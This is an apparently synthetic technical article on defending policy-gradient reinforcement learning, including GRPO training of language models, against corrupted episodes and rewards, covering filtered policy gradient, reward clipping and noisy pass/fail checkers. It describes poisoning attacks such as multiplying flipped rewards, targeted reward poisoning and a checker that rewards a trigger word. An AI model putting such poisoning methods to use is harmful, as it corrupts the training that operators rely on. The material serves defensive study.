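# Filtering outlier gradients in policy-gradient reinforcement learning when some of the data are corrupted

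## How corrupted episodes mislead a policy-gradient learner

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, represent the agent's behaviour as a function with adjustable parameters. They run the agent many times, estimate from those runs which change to the parameters would raise the reward, and adjust the parameters slightly in that direction. The estimate is an average over the runs, so a single sufficiently extreme value can shift it arbitrarily far. When some of the runs come from hostile users, broken sensors or machines outside the operator's control, whoever supplies them can steer the agent.

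Outlier-gradient filtering defends against this. Before each update, the learner compares each run's contribution, discards those that deviate most, and updates on the rest. The main worked-out version is Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021).

### The agent, its episodes and their value

A walking robot, for example, might earn reward for forward speed. At each time step, the robot is in a state (its joint angles and velocities), takes an action (a set of motor torques), receives a reward (its forward speed in metres per second) and moves to the next state. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An episode, also called a trajectory, is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of the robot.

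The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks steadily at 1 metre per second collects a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

Suppose that in one state the robot can either push off or shuffle. Pushing off carries it into the steady gait worth 10, while shuffling leaves it moving at 0.8 metres per second, which is worth 8. These are the actions' Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected discounted return after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. If the policy picks each action half the time, the state is worth 9 on average. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus that average, so pushing off has an advantage of +1 and shuffling has an advantage of −1. Given these exact values, the learner would make pushing off more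 likely, but it has to estimate them from episodes.

### Why the gradient is an average

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the return the policy earns on average. $J$ is a sum over all possible episodes, each episode's return multiplied by its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of $J$ is again a probability-weighted sum over episodes, in other words an expected value. The logarithm also splits the probability of an episode into separate terms, some for the policy's choice of actions and some for the environment's response. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, so the learner needs no model of the physics. As OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* explains, a sample mean can then stand in for the expected value:

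$$\nabla J(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes and $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. Each episode shifts the parameters to make its own actions more likely, in proportion to its return. Practical algorithms replace $R_i$ with a less noisy quantity, such as the rewards that came after the action or the advantage, which reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value. The update is still a mean of terms that each scale with the rewards in one episode, and the formula doesn't limit how large a term can get.

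Natural policy gradient (NPG), the method that FPG protects, corrects this direction for the geometry of the policy. Changes of the same size in $\theta$ can alter the robot's behaviour a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. NPG therefore multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average of $\nabla\log\pi\,(\nabla\log\pi)^\top$ over the states and actions the policy visits. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Sun, 2022) gives an equivalent method that avoids inverting $F$ explicitly, which is to find the vector $w$ for which $w^\top\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ best predicts the advantage in the least-squares sense. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives $Fw = (1-\gamma)\nabla J$, so $w$ is the natural gradient up to a constant that the step size can absorb.

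For their theory Zhang and colleagues use a simpler variant. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a fixed list of numbers, the features, describing a state and an action. Each update collects $M$ episodes, takes from each one a state, an action and an estimated Q-value $\widehat Q_i$, and solves

$$w = \arg\min_{\|w\|\le W} \sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\widehat Q_i - w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta w,$$

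with $\eta$ the step size and $W$ a cap on the length of $w$. This regression predicts Q-values where Sun's predicts advantages. If the features can express the Q-values exactly, as the theory assumes, the same $w$ solves both, because the difference between a Q-value and an advantage is the same for every action in a state.

The step multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\,w^\top\phi(s,a))$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that in the simplest case this is the multiplicative-weights rule, with the advantages as the payoffs. In the robot's choice between two actions, with $\eta = 0.5$ and correct Q-values of 10 and 8, one update raises the probability of pushing off from 50% to 73%.

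The estimates $\widehat Q_i$ are noisy. To get one, the learner runs the policy, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and records the state and action where it stops. It then continues from there, again stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and adds up the rewards without discounting them. The chance of still running after $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$, so the random stopping replaces the discount and the sum is correct on average. Individual estimates vary widely, though. For a push-off whose true value is 10, the standard deviation of a single uncorrupted estimate is about 9.5, and more than one uncorrupted episode in a hundred gives an estimate above 40. A defence can't just discard whatever looks odd, because uncorrupted data look odd fairly often.

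### What one false episode does

Let the robot collect 100 episodes, 50 with a push-off and 50 with a shuffle, and let the features do no more than record which action it took. Least squares then returns the average $\widehat Q$ for each action. (The figures in this example are invented, and they leave aside sampling noise and the cap $W$.)

Someone now falsifies a single push-off episode by flipping the sign of its rewards and multiplying them by 64. That episode's estimate becomes −640 instead of 10. The average for pushing off falls from 10 to $(49\times 10 - 640)/50 = -3$, while the average for shuffling stays at 8. After one update the probability of pushing off is about 0.4%, whereas honest data would have taken it to 73%. Any multiplier above 9 would have been enough to bring the better action's average below the worse one's.

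The damage also outlasts the update, because the updated policy collects the data for the next one. A robot that pushes off 0.4% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of never pushing off in its next hundred visits to that state, so the evidence that would correct the mistake becomes rare. The FPG theory lessens this problem by assuming that the learner can start episodes from a distribution of states and actions that covers what the best policy does. A robot that always starts from the same standing position does not meet this assumption.

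Zhang and colleagues used the same flip-and-multiply attack in an experiment close to the running example. They trained Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for running forward, with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard neural-network relative of NPG. When they replaced each reward $r$ with $-100r$ in 1% of the episodes, the cheetah learned to run backward. This may be because the average reward over all episodes at forward speed $v$ is $0.99v - 0.01\times100v = -0.01v$, which makes running forward slightly unprofitable. But plain TRPO also failed with a multiplier of 64 in all six simulated bodies they tried, even though the same average is still positive, at $0.35v$. The likely reason, as in the push-off example, is that each update uses a limited batch, so one enormous term can scramble the update's direction well before the multiplier is large enough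 to reverse the average reward.

An operator watching the training curves might not notice the corruption. OpenAI's tutorial warns that the loss a policy-gradient program minimises does not measure performance, and advises watching the average return instead. Here the recorded return includes the falsified rewards, so it can also be misleading.

Q-learning also averages its data in this way, although it estimates a table of Q-values directly and updates it one observation at a time. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved that an adversary who corrupts a small fraction of the rewards can make the algorithm's errors arbitrarily large.

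### The ε-contamination model

To prove that a defence works, one has to specify what the attacker can do. For a fixed dataset, the standard assumption in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly false data, is that the adversary reads all the data, knows the estimator, and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries with whatever he likes. A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset, since the data it collects depend on what it has already learned. The ε-contamination model of Zhang and colleagues therefore also has to specify the order in which the learner and the adversary act.

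1. The adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm completely, and has watched every interaction so far.
2. At each time step he sees the current state, the action the agent has just taken, and the honest reward and next state that the environment returned. Only then does he decide whether to replace them. The false reward can be any real number and the false next state any state at all.
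3. If training lasts $K$ episodes, he can tamper with at most $\varepsilon K$ of them. This is his only limit.

In the robot example, the adversary can wait until the robot pushes off successfully, then report a reward of minus one million and a state in which the robot lies on its back. An episode counts as one corruption whether the adversary falsifies one step or all of them. The analysis assumes the adversary can go further and choose any state, action and estimated Q-value for a corrupted episode, so each such episode enters the regression as one arbitrary data point.

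The limit applies to training as a whole, not to each update. Suppose training takes 100,000 episodes in 1,000 updates of 100 each, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The adversary can then falsify 1,000 episodes. He can place one in every update, as in the push-off example, or falsify every episode in ten updates. Those ten updates contain no honest episodes for comparison, so no filter could identify the false ones. The learner then has to rely on the other 990 updates and on the cap $W$, which limits how far each bad step can move the policy. The attack in the FPG experiments is spread evenly across updates. Sun's tutorial describes it as falsifying $\varepsilon M$ of the $M$ episodes in each update.

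The learner is judged by its optimality gap, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. Both values are measured in the uncorrupted environment, so the adversary cannot alter the evaluation itself. No learner can guarantee a gap smaller than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$, however much data it collects.

### Weaker adversaries, and different ones

Most earlier theory assumed a much weaker adversary, who could change rewards but not transitions and had to fix the reward function for a whole episode before it began. In the robot example, he could decide that the next episode would reward walking backward, but he could not alter the physics or revise the rewards after seeing a push-off. The learner could exploit this restriction by randomising its actions, because the adversary had to commit before knowing which actions would be drawn. Under ε-contamination,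 he sees the drawn actions before choosing how to corrupt the episode.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, allowed corrupted transitions as well. Before each episode, their adversary sees the learner's chosen policy and the history of earlier episodes, then decides whether to replace the environment with another of its choosing. It still chooses before the learner acts. The larger difference is that the adversary corrupts $C$ episodes in total, a number the learner does not know, and the guarantee gets worse as $C$ grows.

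That guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the learner gives up during training compared with the best policy. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and with everything except $C$ and the number of steps $T$ held fixed, the leading term is of order $C\sqrt T$. The bound on the average loss per step is therefore of order $C/\sqrt T$, which goes to zero if $C$ stays fixed as $T$ grows. If $C$ is instead a constant fraction of $T$, $C = \varepsilon T$, the bound on the average loss becomes of order $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, which grows without limit. The bound is uninformative once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$, so the share of corrupted episodes it can cover shrinks as training gets longer. Ignoring constants and the length of an episode, the limit is roughly 1,000 corrupted episodes in a million (0.1%) and 10,000 in a hundred million (0.01%).

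The earlier result addresses a harder problem than FPG in two respects. The learner of Lykouris and colleagues has to explore the environment unaided, whereas FPG assumes a starting distribution that already reaches the relevant states. Their learner is also judged on the reward it loses in every episode, while FPG's guarantee covers only the final policy.

A third way to limit the adversary is to select at random which observations it may corrupt. In this setup, called the Huber model after the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary controls only the replacement values. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, apply the model to Q-learning. At every time step, with some small probability, the adversary can replace the reward with any number, however large, and with another small probability it can replace the next state.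 *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) applies the model to rewards alone. Both papers allow the corrupted share of the data to stay constant however long training lasts.

The Huber adversary can't choose when to corrupt a reward, but he gets a chance at every step, whereas ε-contamination limits the fraction of whole episodes that are corrupted. With a 1% chance per step and episodes of 100 steps, 63% of episodes contain at least one false reward, far more than an adversary limited to 1% of episodes could corrupt. Filtering whole episodes suits corruption that affects whole episodes, but if a sensor glitches at random steps, the learner would discard most of its data.

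Some recent work still states the corruption budget as a count. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that learns from people's judgements of its behaviour, with one label for each of $K$ episodes. The adversary can flip at most $C$ labels and, much as in ε-contamination, sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it.

### Who supplies the episodes

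Whether a constant fraction is the right assumption depends on where the data come from. A fixed number of false episodes describes a one-off intrusion well enough, and longer training dilutes the harm. A fixed number is the wrong description if outsiders supply episodes for as long as the system runs. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are hostile. They account for about 1% of the conversations in both the first week and the hundredth, so $C$ grows in proportion to the total. Collecting more conversations averages away the honest noise but doesn't reduce the hostile share.

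The chatbot also shows why the model lets the adversary change transitions. *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021), the thesis of FPG's first author, describes a chatbot that learns from the sentiment of its users' replies. When it compliments a friendly user, the user thanks it, which counts as a positive reward. A hostile user feigns anger, which counts as a negative one. The reply is also the next state of the conversation, so the user controls both the reward and the environment during that conversation. The model counts corruption by episode because the user has no control over other people's conversations.

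Corrupted data can also come from outside machines. If an operator collects episodes on 100 computers and one sends back false results, 1% of the data in every update is false until someone finds that machine.

FPG replaces only the regression step of NPG. The learner first fits $w$ to all the episodes, as before. It then applies SEVER, a procedure from Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), to the episodes' sample gradients, where a sample gradient is the gradient of one episode's squared error in the regression. SEVER finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, called the top singular direction, and gives each episode an outlier score, which is the squared distance of its gradient from the average along that direction. The learner removes the episodes with the highest scores, refits $w$ to the rest, and repeats until the average score, which equals the variance along that direction,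 is no longer suspiciously large. Then it updates $\theta$ with the final $w$. In the push-off example, the episode with the false estimate of −640 gets a score more than a thousand times that of a typical uncorrupted push-off. After that episode is removed, the refit returns the estimated value of pushing off to 10, and the update brings the probability of pushing off to 73%.

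## Deciding whether to filter: bounded and unbounded rewards

Filtering adds several refits to every update and sometimes discards honest episodes. Whether it is worthwhile depends first on how large a corrupted reward can be. In the push-off example, one false episode did damage because its estimate was −640. If the adversary had been limited to rewards between 0 and 1, his lowest possible estimate would have been 0. The average for pushing off would have fallen from 10 to 9.8, still well above the 8 for shuffling, and the update would have moved in the right direction without a filter.

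### When corrupted rewards stay in the honest range

Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a guarantee for plain NPG, their Theorem 4.1. The adversary keeps every power of the ε-contamination model except one: his false rewards must lie in $[0,1]$, the interval that also contains the average honest rewards. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected optimality gap is then no more than the larger of two terms. One is $\alpha$, the gap the operator would accept on clean data, which more episodes make smaller. The other is the corruption term:

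$$W\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\kappa\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\kappa$, the relative condition number, measures how well the starting states in training cover the states the best policy visits (1 is very good, large is bad). This term depends on $\varepsilon$, so running more episodes doesn't reduce it. The operator doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ to choose the step size or the number of episodes.

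The proof depends on Lemma 4.2, a bound for a single regression. Write $x_i$ for the features of sample $i$ and $y_i$ for its estimated Q-value. The gradient of its squared error is $2(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. Its length is bounded because the features have length at most 1, $w$ has length at most $W$, and $y_i$ is at most $H$. The learner estimates each Q-value by adding up rewards until a random stop, so with rewards of at most 1 an estimate can't exceed the number of steps in the run. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 episodes, the chance that any run lasts beyond 87 steps is about 1%, so $H \approx 87$.

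Each sample gradient therefore has length at most $2(W+H)$, and swapping an honest sample for a false one moves the sum by at most twice that. If the adversary swaps a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the average gradient moves by at most $4(W+H)\varepsilon$, whatever he puts in. The learner's $w$ minimises the corrupted loss, so at that point the true loss can still slope downhill, but no more steeply than $4(W+H)\varepsilon$ plus sampling noise. The loss is convex, and the best $w$ is at a distance of order $W$, so the remaining error is at most the slope times that distance. Zhang and colleagues get

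$$\text{mean squared error of the Q-values} \;\le\; 4\,(W^2 + WH)\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{M}\log\tfrac{4d}{p}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-p$, where $M$ is the number of episodes in the update and $d$ the number of features.

The squared error grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and by a standard regret lemma for NPG, the resulting gap is proportional to the square root of that error, which gives the $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Doubling the corruption in one update therefore raises that update's term by only 41%, so an adversary with a fixed budget makes this bound worst by corrupting every update equally.

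The theorem is more useful for showing how the harm depends on the corruption than for estimating its size. For the robot with two actions, perfect coverage ($\kappa = 1$), $\gamma = 0.9$, $W = 13$ and 1% corruption, the explicit constants from the proof give a corruption term of about 650, but no policy in that environment can be worth more than 10. Two conclusions do carry over to practice. The harm from bounded corruption shrinks with $\varepsilon$, and it has a limit that the adversary can't raise. The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate is also better than the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate that Zhang and colleagues prove for FPG, though theirs holds for corrupted rewards of any size. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.32.

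### What a large multiplier does

The same argument works for any bounded reward range, not only $[0,1]$. If false rewards can reach size $B$, then $H$ becomes $BH$ and the bound grows with $B$, so there is no bound when $B$ is unlimited.

The damage from the flip-and-multiply attack grows with the multiplier $\delta$. If each sample gradient is proportional to the rewards in its episode and 1% of episodes are corrupted, the mean gradient shrinks to $0.99 - 0.01\,\delta$ times its uncorrupted value, as the average reward did in the Half-Cheetah experiment. This factor is 0.35 at $\delta = 64$ and becomes negative only when $\delta$ exceeds 99.

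The attack does most of its damage by increasing the variance. Multiplying a gradient by 64 multiplies its square by 4,096, so the variance of a sample gradient becomes about $0.99 + 0.01 \times 4096 \approx 42$ times what it would be without corruption. The number of samples needed for a given relative precision is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the mean, so it rises by a factor of $42/0.35^2$, or about 340.

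| Multiplier $\delta$ | Mean gradient (honest = 1) | Variance (honest = 1) | Samples for the same relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.04 times |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| 16 | 0.83 | 3.6 | 5 times |
| 32 | 0.67 | 11 | 25 times |
| 64 | 0.35 | 42 | 340 times |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | no number is enough |

This simplified calculation ignores baselines, advantage normalisation and TRPO's step-size limit, treats the noise as much larger than the mean, and holds the policy fixed while samples are collected. It still fits what Zhang and colleagues saw: plain TRPO learned normally on a simulated humanoid at multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, but failed at 64. If the corruption resembles the top rows of the table, an operator can leave the learner unchanged or collect a little more data.

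### Clipping the rewards instead

If the operator knows the range of uncorrupted rewards, they can clip every incoming reward to that range, which takes much less computation than filtering. For example, if the minimum is zero, a reported speed of minus one million becomes zero. Clipping takes one comparison per step, needs no estimate of $\varepsilon$, and turns any attack into the bounded kind that Theorem 4.1 covers. It does not reduce accuracy when uncorrupted rewards never leave the range.

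Large uncorrupted rewards cause the problem that motivates a filter. Zhang and colleagues assume only that uncorrupted rewards have a mean between 0 and 1 and bounded variance, so a single reward can be any size. They allow this because rewards are noisy in some applications.

Clipping rewards can make a learner choose the worse action even when no data are corrupted. In an invented example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 20 in 5% of episodes and 0 otherwise, for a better average of 1. If the learner clips rewards at 1, the second action appears to average only 0.05, so the learner chooses the first. Raising the threshold $C$ restores the second action's true average but lets an adversary report more extreme false rewards. If an adversary corrupts 1% of the second action's episodes, reporting the lowest permitted reward, $-C$, each time, the learner picks the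 better action only if $C$ is between about 13 and 49. A lower threshold removes too much of the real reward, and a higher one lets the false rewards pull the average below 0.5.

If the tails are heavier, so that the second action gives a reward of 100 in 1% of cases, its average reward is still 1, but no threshold works against the same adversary. No other defence would work either, because the adversary could replace nearly all the large rewards with zeros, and nothing in the data would show that they had existed. A defence can recover rare large rewards only if they are clearly more common than the corruption.

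A smooth version of clipping involves the same compromise but shrinks deviations gradually. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) replace each deviation $u$ from a robust centre with $u/\sqrt{1+(u/c)^2}$, which is close to $u$ when $u$ is small and never exceeds the cap $c$ in size. They show that this changes the deviation by at most $|u|^3/(2c^2)$. A deviation half the size of the cap shrinks by about a tenth, and one ten times the cap by nine tenths, whether or not the data behind it were corrupted.

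The case for a filter is strongest when uncorrupted rewards have no tight natural limit and corrupted ones can be far larger still. Rewards based on trading profits might need a filter to guard against such extreme values, but rewards from a speed sensor with a known physical maximum don't.

### One huge reward in a group of sixteen

Some learners limit large rewards as a side effect of how they compute advantages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method for training language models, best known from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An episode here is one written response to a prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

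$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A huge reward increases both the numerator of its advantage and the standard deviation that divides it, so the advantage can't grow without limit. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) gives the exact value for the simplest case, in which one reward in a group of $G$ is positive and the rest are zero. The outlier's advantage is then $\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the reward is. In a group of 16, that is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$.

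A large false reward also distorts the advantages of the other 15 responses. Suppose eight responses are correct and earn 1, and eight are wrong and earn 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1. If someone then gives one wrong response a reward of 1,000, its advantage becomes 3.87, while the correct responses get −0.256 and the remaining wrong ones −0.260. The gap between correct and wrong shrinks from 2 to 0.004, so the update discourages both almost equally. Li and colleagues prove that, as the false reward grows, the advantage of every honestly rewarded response tends to the same value, $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$.

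Even so, the harm stays within one prompt's group. If 1% of responses carry such a reward, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one, and the model learns little or nothing true from them. The other 85% are unaffected. This is much less harmful than the plain average in the push-off example, where one episode could overturn the whole update.

Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, lacks this protection because it skips the division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The false response in the example then has an advantage of 937. There is still good reason to skip the division when honest rewards are noisy and close together, because dividing by their small standard deviation scales the noise up to the size of ordinary advantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better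 results without the division in a similar setting.

Replacing the mean and standard deviation with robust versions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) subtracts the group's median and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. It is meant for small groups, where a single high reward raises the mean and turns positive advantages negative. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the change raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two responses per prompt, close to the 84.5% that ordinary GRPO reached with eight.

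Those rewards were uncorrupted, however. When one reward is false and huge, using the median preserves the contrast among the responses with uncorrupted rewards but doesn't limit the outlier's advantage. Adding a seventeenth response to the example, a wrong one with an uncorrupted reward, makes the median and the median absolute deviation both 1, so the response with the false reward gets an advantage of 999. Li and colleagues prove that any formula using raw deviations and one shared scale either lets the outlier's advantage grow without limit or loses the contrast among the other responses. Their remedy is the smooth clipping described above.

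### Wrong verdicts from a pass/fail checker

In much GRPO training, a program checks the response and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so even false rewards are bounded. False rewards are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were rewritten but mathematically identical to the reference.

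Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that when a checker's errors are random, the direction of learning depends on $J$, the share of correct responses that pass minus the share of wrong responses that pass. In their analysis of GRPO, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, the model improves, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it becomes more likely to give wrong responses. Flipping 1% of verdicts at random gives $J = 0.98$, the same loss of signal as in the first row of the table above. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning also changed at $J = 0$.

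The claim that noise only slows training holds for unlimited training in a simplified model. When the amount of training is fixed, noise also lowers the final score. Gupta and Joshi list Rad and colleagues' own results at $J = 0.3$ as 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The final score therefore depends on more than $J$. Tolerance for noise also varies between language models. In another study in the survey, a Qwen model trained with 40% of questions flipped lost about four points, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

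Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report the most encouraging figures, but these need careful reading. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and inverted all the test results in a group of responses with probability $p$. Average performance stayed within one point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, then fell clearly from 40%. At 20%, the confidence interval still allows a loss of nearly three points. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so the average advantage of each response is $1-2p$ times its value without noise, and these averages keep the same ranking within the group when $p < 1/2$.

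An adversary who corrupts individual episodes changes some responses in a group and leaves others intact. When Plesner and colleagues inverted single responses at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 0.891. The 0.864 comes from only two runs, but the direction was the same for a second model.

If the error rates are known, the learner can correct for them without identifying which verdicts are false. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this with a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones. One of its two corrections subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. The average reward, taken over the checker's errors, is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Results were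 close to those with clean rewards. The correction has to come after the group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

All of this assumes that errors don't depend on what the model writes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether they do matters more than the error rate. In one experiment they describe, the checker wrongly passed responses with the trigger word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker, although the false rewards were never larger than 1. The experiment violates the other assumption of Theorem 4.1, a fixed $\varepsilon$, because the corrupted share climbs from a few responses to nearly all of them as the model learns the trigger. A gradient filter can't fix this at that stage, since the responses without the trigger have become the outliers.

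The evidence on language models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards, so good scores for that model on the benchmark under noisy rewards are weak evidence of robustness.

### Environments that resist poisoning

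How much an attacker can achieve depends on the environment as well as on the size of the corrupted rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out which environments an attacker can poison with little total change to the rewards. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. The attacker changes only rewards, in as many episodes as he likes, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. An environment is attackable if he can make the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in almost all of $T$ episodes while the total amount by which he changes rewards grows more slowly than $T$.

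The test is a convex optimisation problem. It looks for false reward parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target action the largest possible lead $m$ over every alternative:

$$\max\; m \quad\text{such that}\quad Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + m$$

for every other action $a$ in every state the target policy visits. The rewards of the target actions must stay at their true values, and $\theta^\dagger$ must stay within a fixed length. The environment is attackable exactly when the best $m$ is positive.

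The requirement on the target actions means the attack needs little corruption. The attacker has to corrupt the data only when the learner takes a non-target action, and a learner whose average regret goes to zero takes such actions less and less often.

The attack can fail when the features link the actions' rewards. Suppose an episode lasts one step and the target action's features are the average of two rival actions' features. The target's reward is then always the average of the rivals' rewards, so no choice of $\theta^\dagger$ can make it higher than both. In the push-off example, each action has its own feature, so the attacker can lower the reward for pushing off without changing the reward for shuffling.

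Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, including Half-Cheetah, where the attacker wanted the cheetah to run backward. They learned linear representations of each task and collected 100 that the test marked as attackable and 100 that it marked as robust. Attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the representations marked attackable and failed on 88% to 93% of those marked robust. Different representations of the same task got different labels, so a label applies only to the representation a learner uses and doesn't establish whether the task itself is robust.

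"Robust" also has a limited meaning here. It means that a successful attack requires total corruption proportional to the number of episodes. An attacker with a fixed limit on total corruption eventually falls short of that, but the ε-contamination adversary need not. This adversary corrupts a constant share of all episodes and can change each reward by any amount, so the total corruption can grow at least as fast as the number of episodes. The 2026 result therefore gives an operator facing this adversary no reason to leave out the filter.

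## Choosing how much to remove: bias against variance

Removing too few samples leaves corrupted ones in the average, and removing too many discards uncorrupted ones that happen to be extreme. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to decide how many to remove. With a threshold rule, the filter removes high-scoring samples until the variance of the sample gradients, in the direction where they vary most, falls below a set limit. With a fixed cut, it removes a set fraction of the samples, whatever the variance. The proofs for SEVER and FPG use the threshold rule, but the experiments use the fixed cut.

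### The cost of removing honest samples

Take $n$ honest numbers, such as the sample gradients along one direction, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $u_i = x_i - \mu$ for their deviations, and suppose the filter removes a set $R$ that contains a fraction $q$ of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Bigl|\sum_{i\in R}u_i\Bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{qn}\,\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}u_i^2\Bigr)^{1/2} \;\le\; \sqrt{qn}\,\sqrt{n\sigma^2} \;=\; n\sigma\sqrt q .$$

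The deviations of all $n$ samples from their mean sum to zero, so the deviations of the remaining samples sum to the negative of the removed samples' total. Dividing this sum by the $(1-q)n$ samples that remain shows that the mean moves by at most $\sigma\sqrt q/(1-q)$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt q$ when $q$ is small. Removing 1% of honest samples can therefore shift the mean by up to about $0.1\sigma$, and removing 4% by up to about $0.2\sigma$. The shift is this large only if the removed samples all lie far from the mean on the same side and account for nearly all the variance.

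Zhang and colleagues use the same step in their proof for FPG, but with a larger $q$. Their threshold rule draws each cut-off at random between zero and the highest score, so it can also remove many honest samples. With 1% corruption, the proof guarantees only a 90% probability that the filter removes at most 11% of the data.

A bias of $0.1\sigma$ can do more harm than sampling noise of the same size, which is the noise in the average of 100 episodes. If the policy changes slowly, the noise averages down to $0.01\sigma$ over 100 updates, but a bias in a constant direction stays at $0.1\sigma$.

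### What a variance threshold lets through

False samples add both bias and variance. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples lies at distance $D$ from the honest mean, the average of $n$ samples has an expected squared error of about

$$(\varepsilon D)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon D^2}{n}.$$

A threshold limits both terms by limiting $D$. If the operator lets the variance double, the false samples can add $\varepsilon D^2 = \sigma^2$ to it without triggering the filter. They can then be at a distance of $D = \sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and cause a bias of $\varepsilon D = \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the distance is $10\sigma$ and the bias is $0.1\sigma$, the same as the worst-case bias from removing 1% of honest samples. The FPG proof sets the limit at about four times the honest variance, which allows a distance of about $17\sigma$ and a bias of about $0.17\sigma$.

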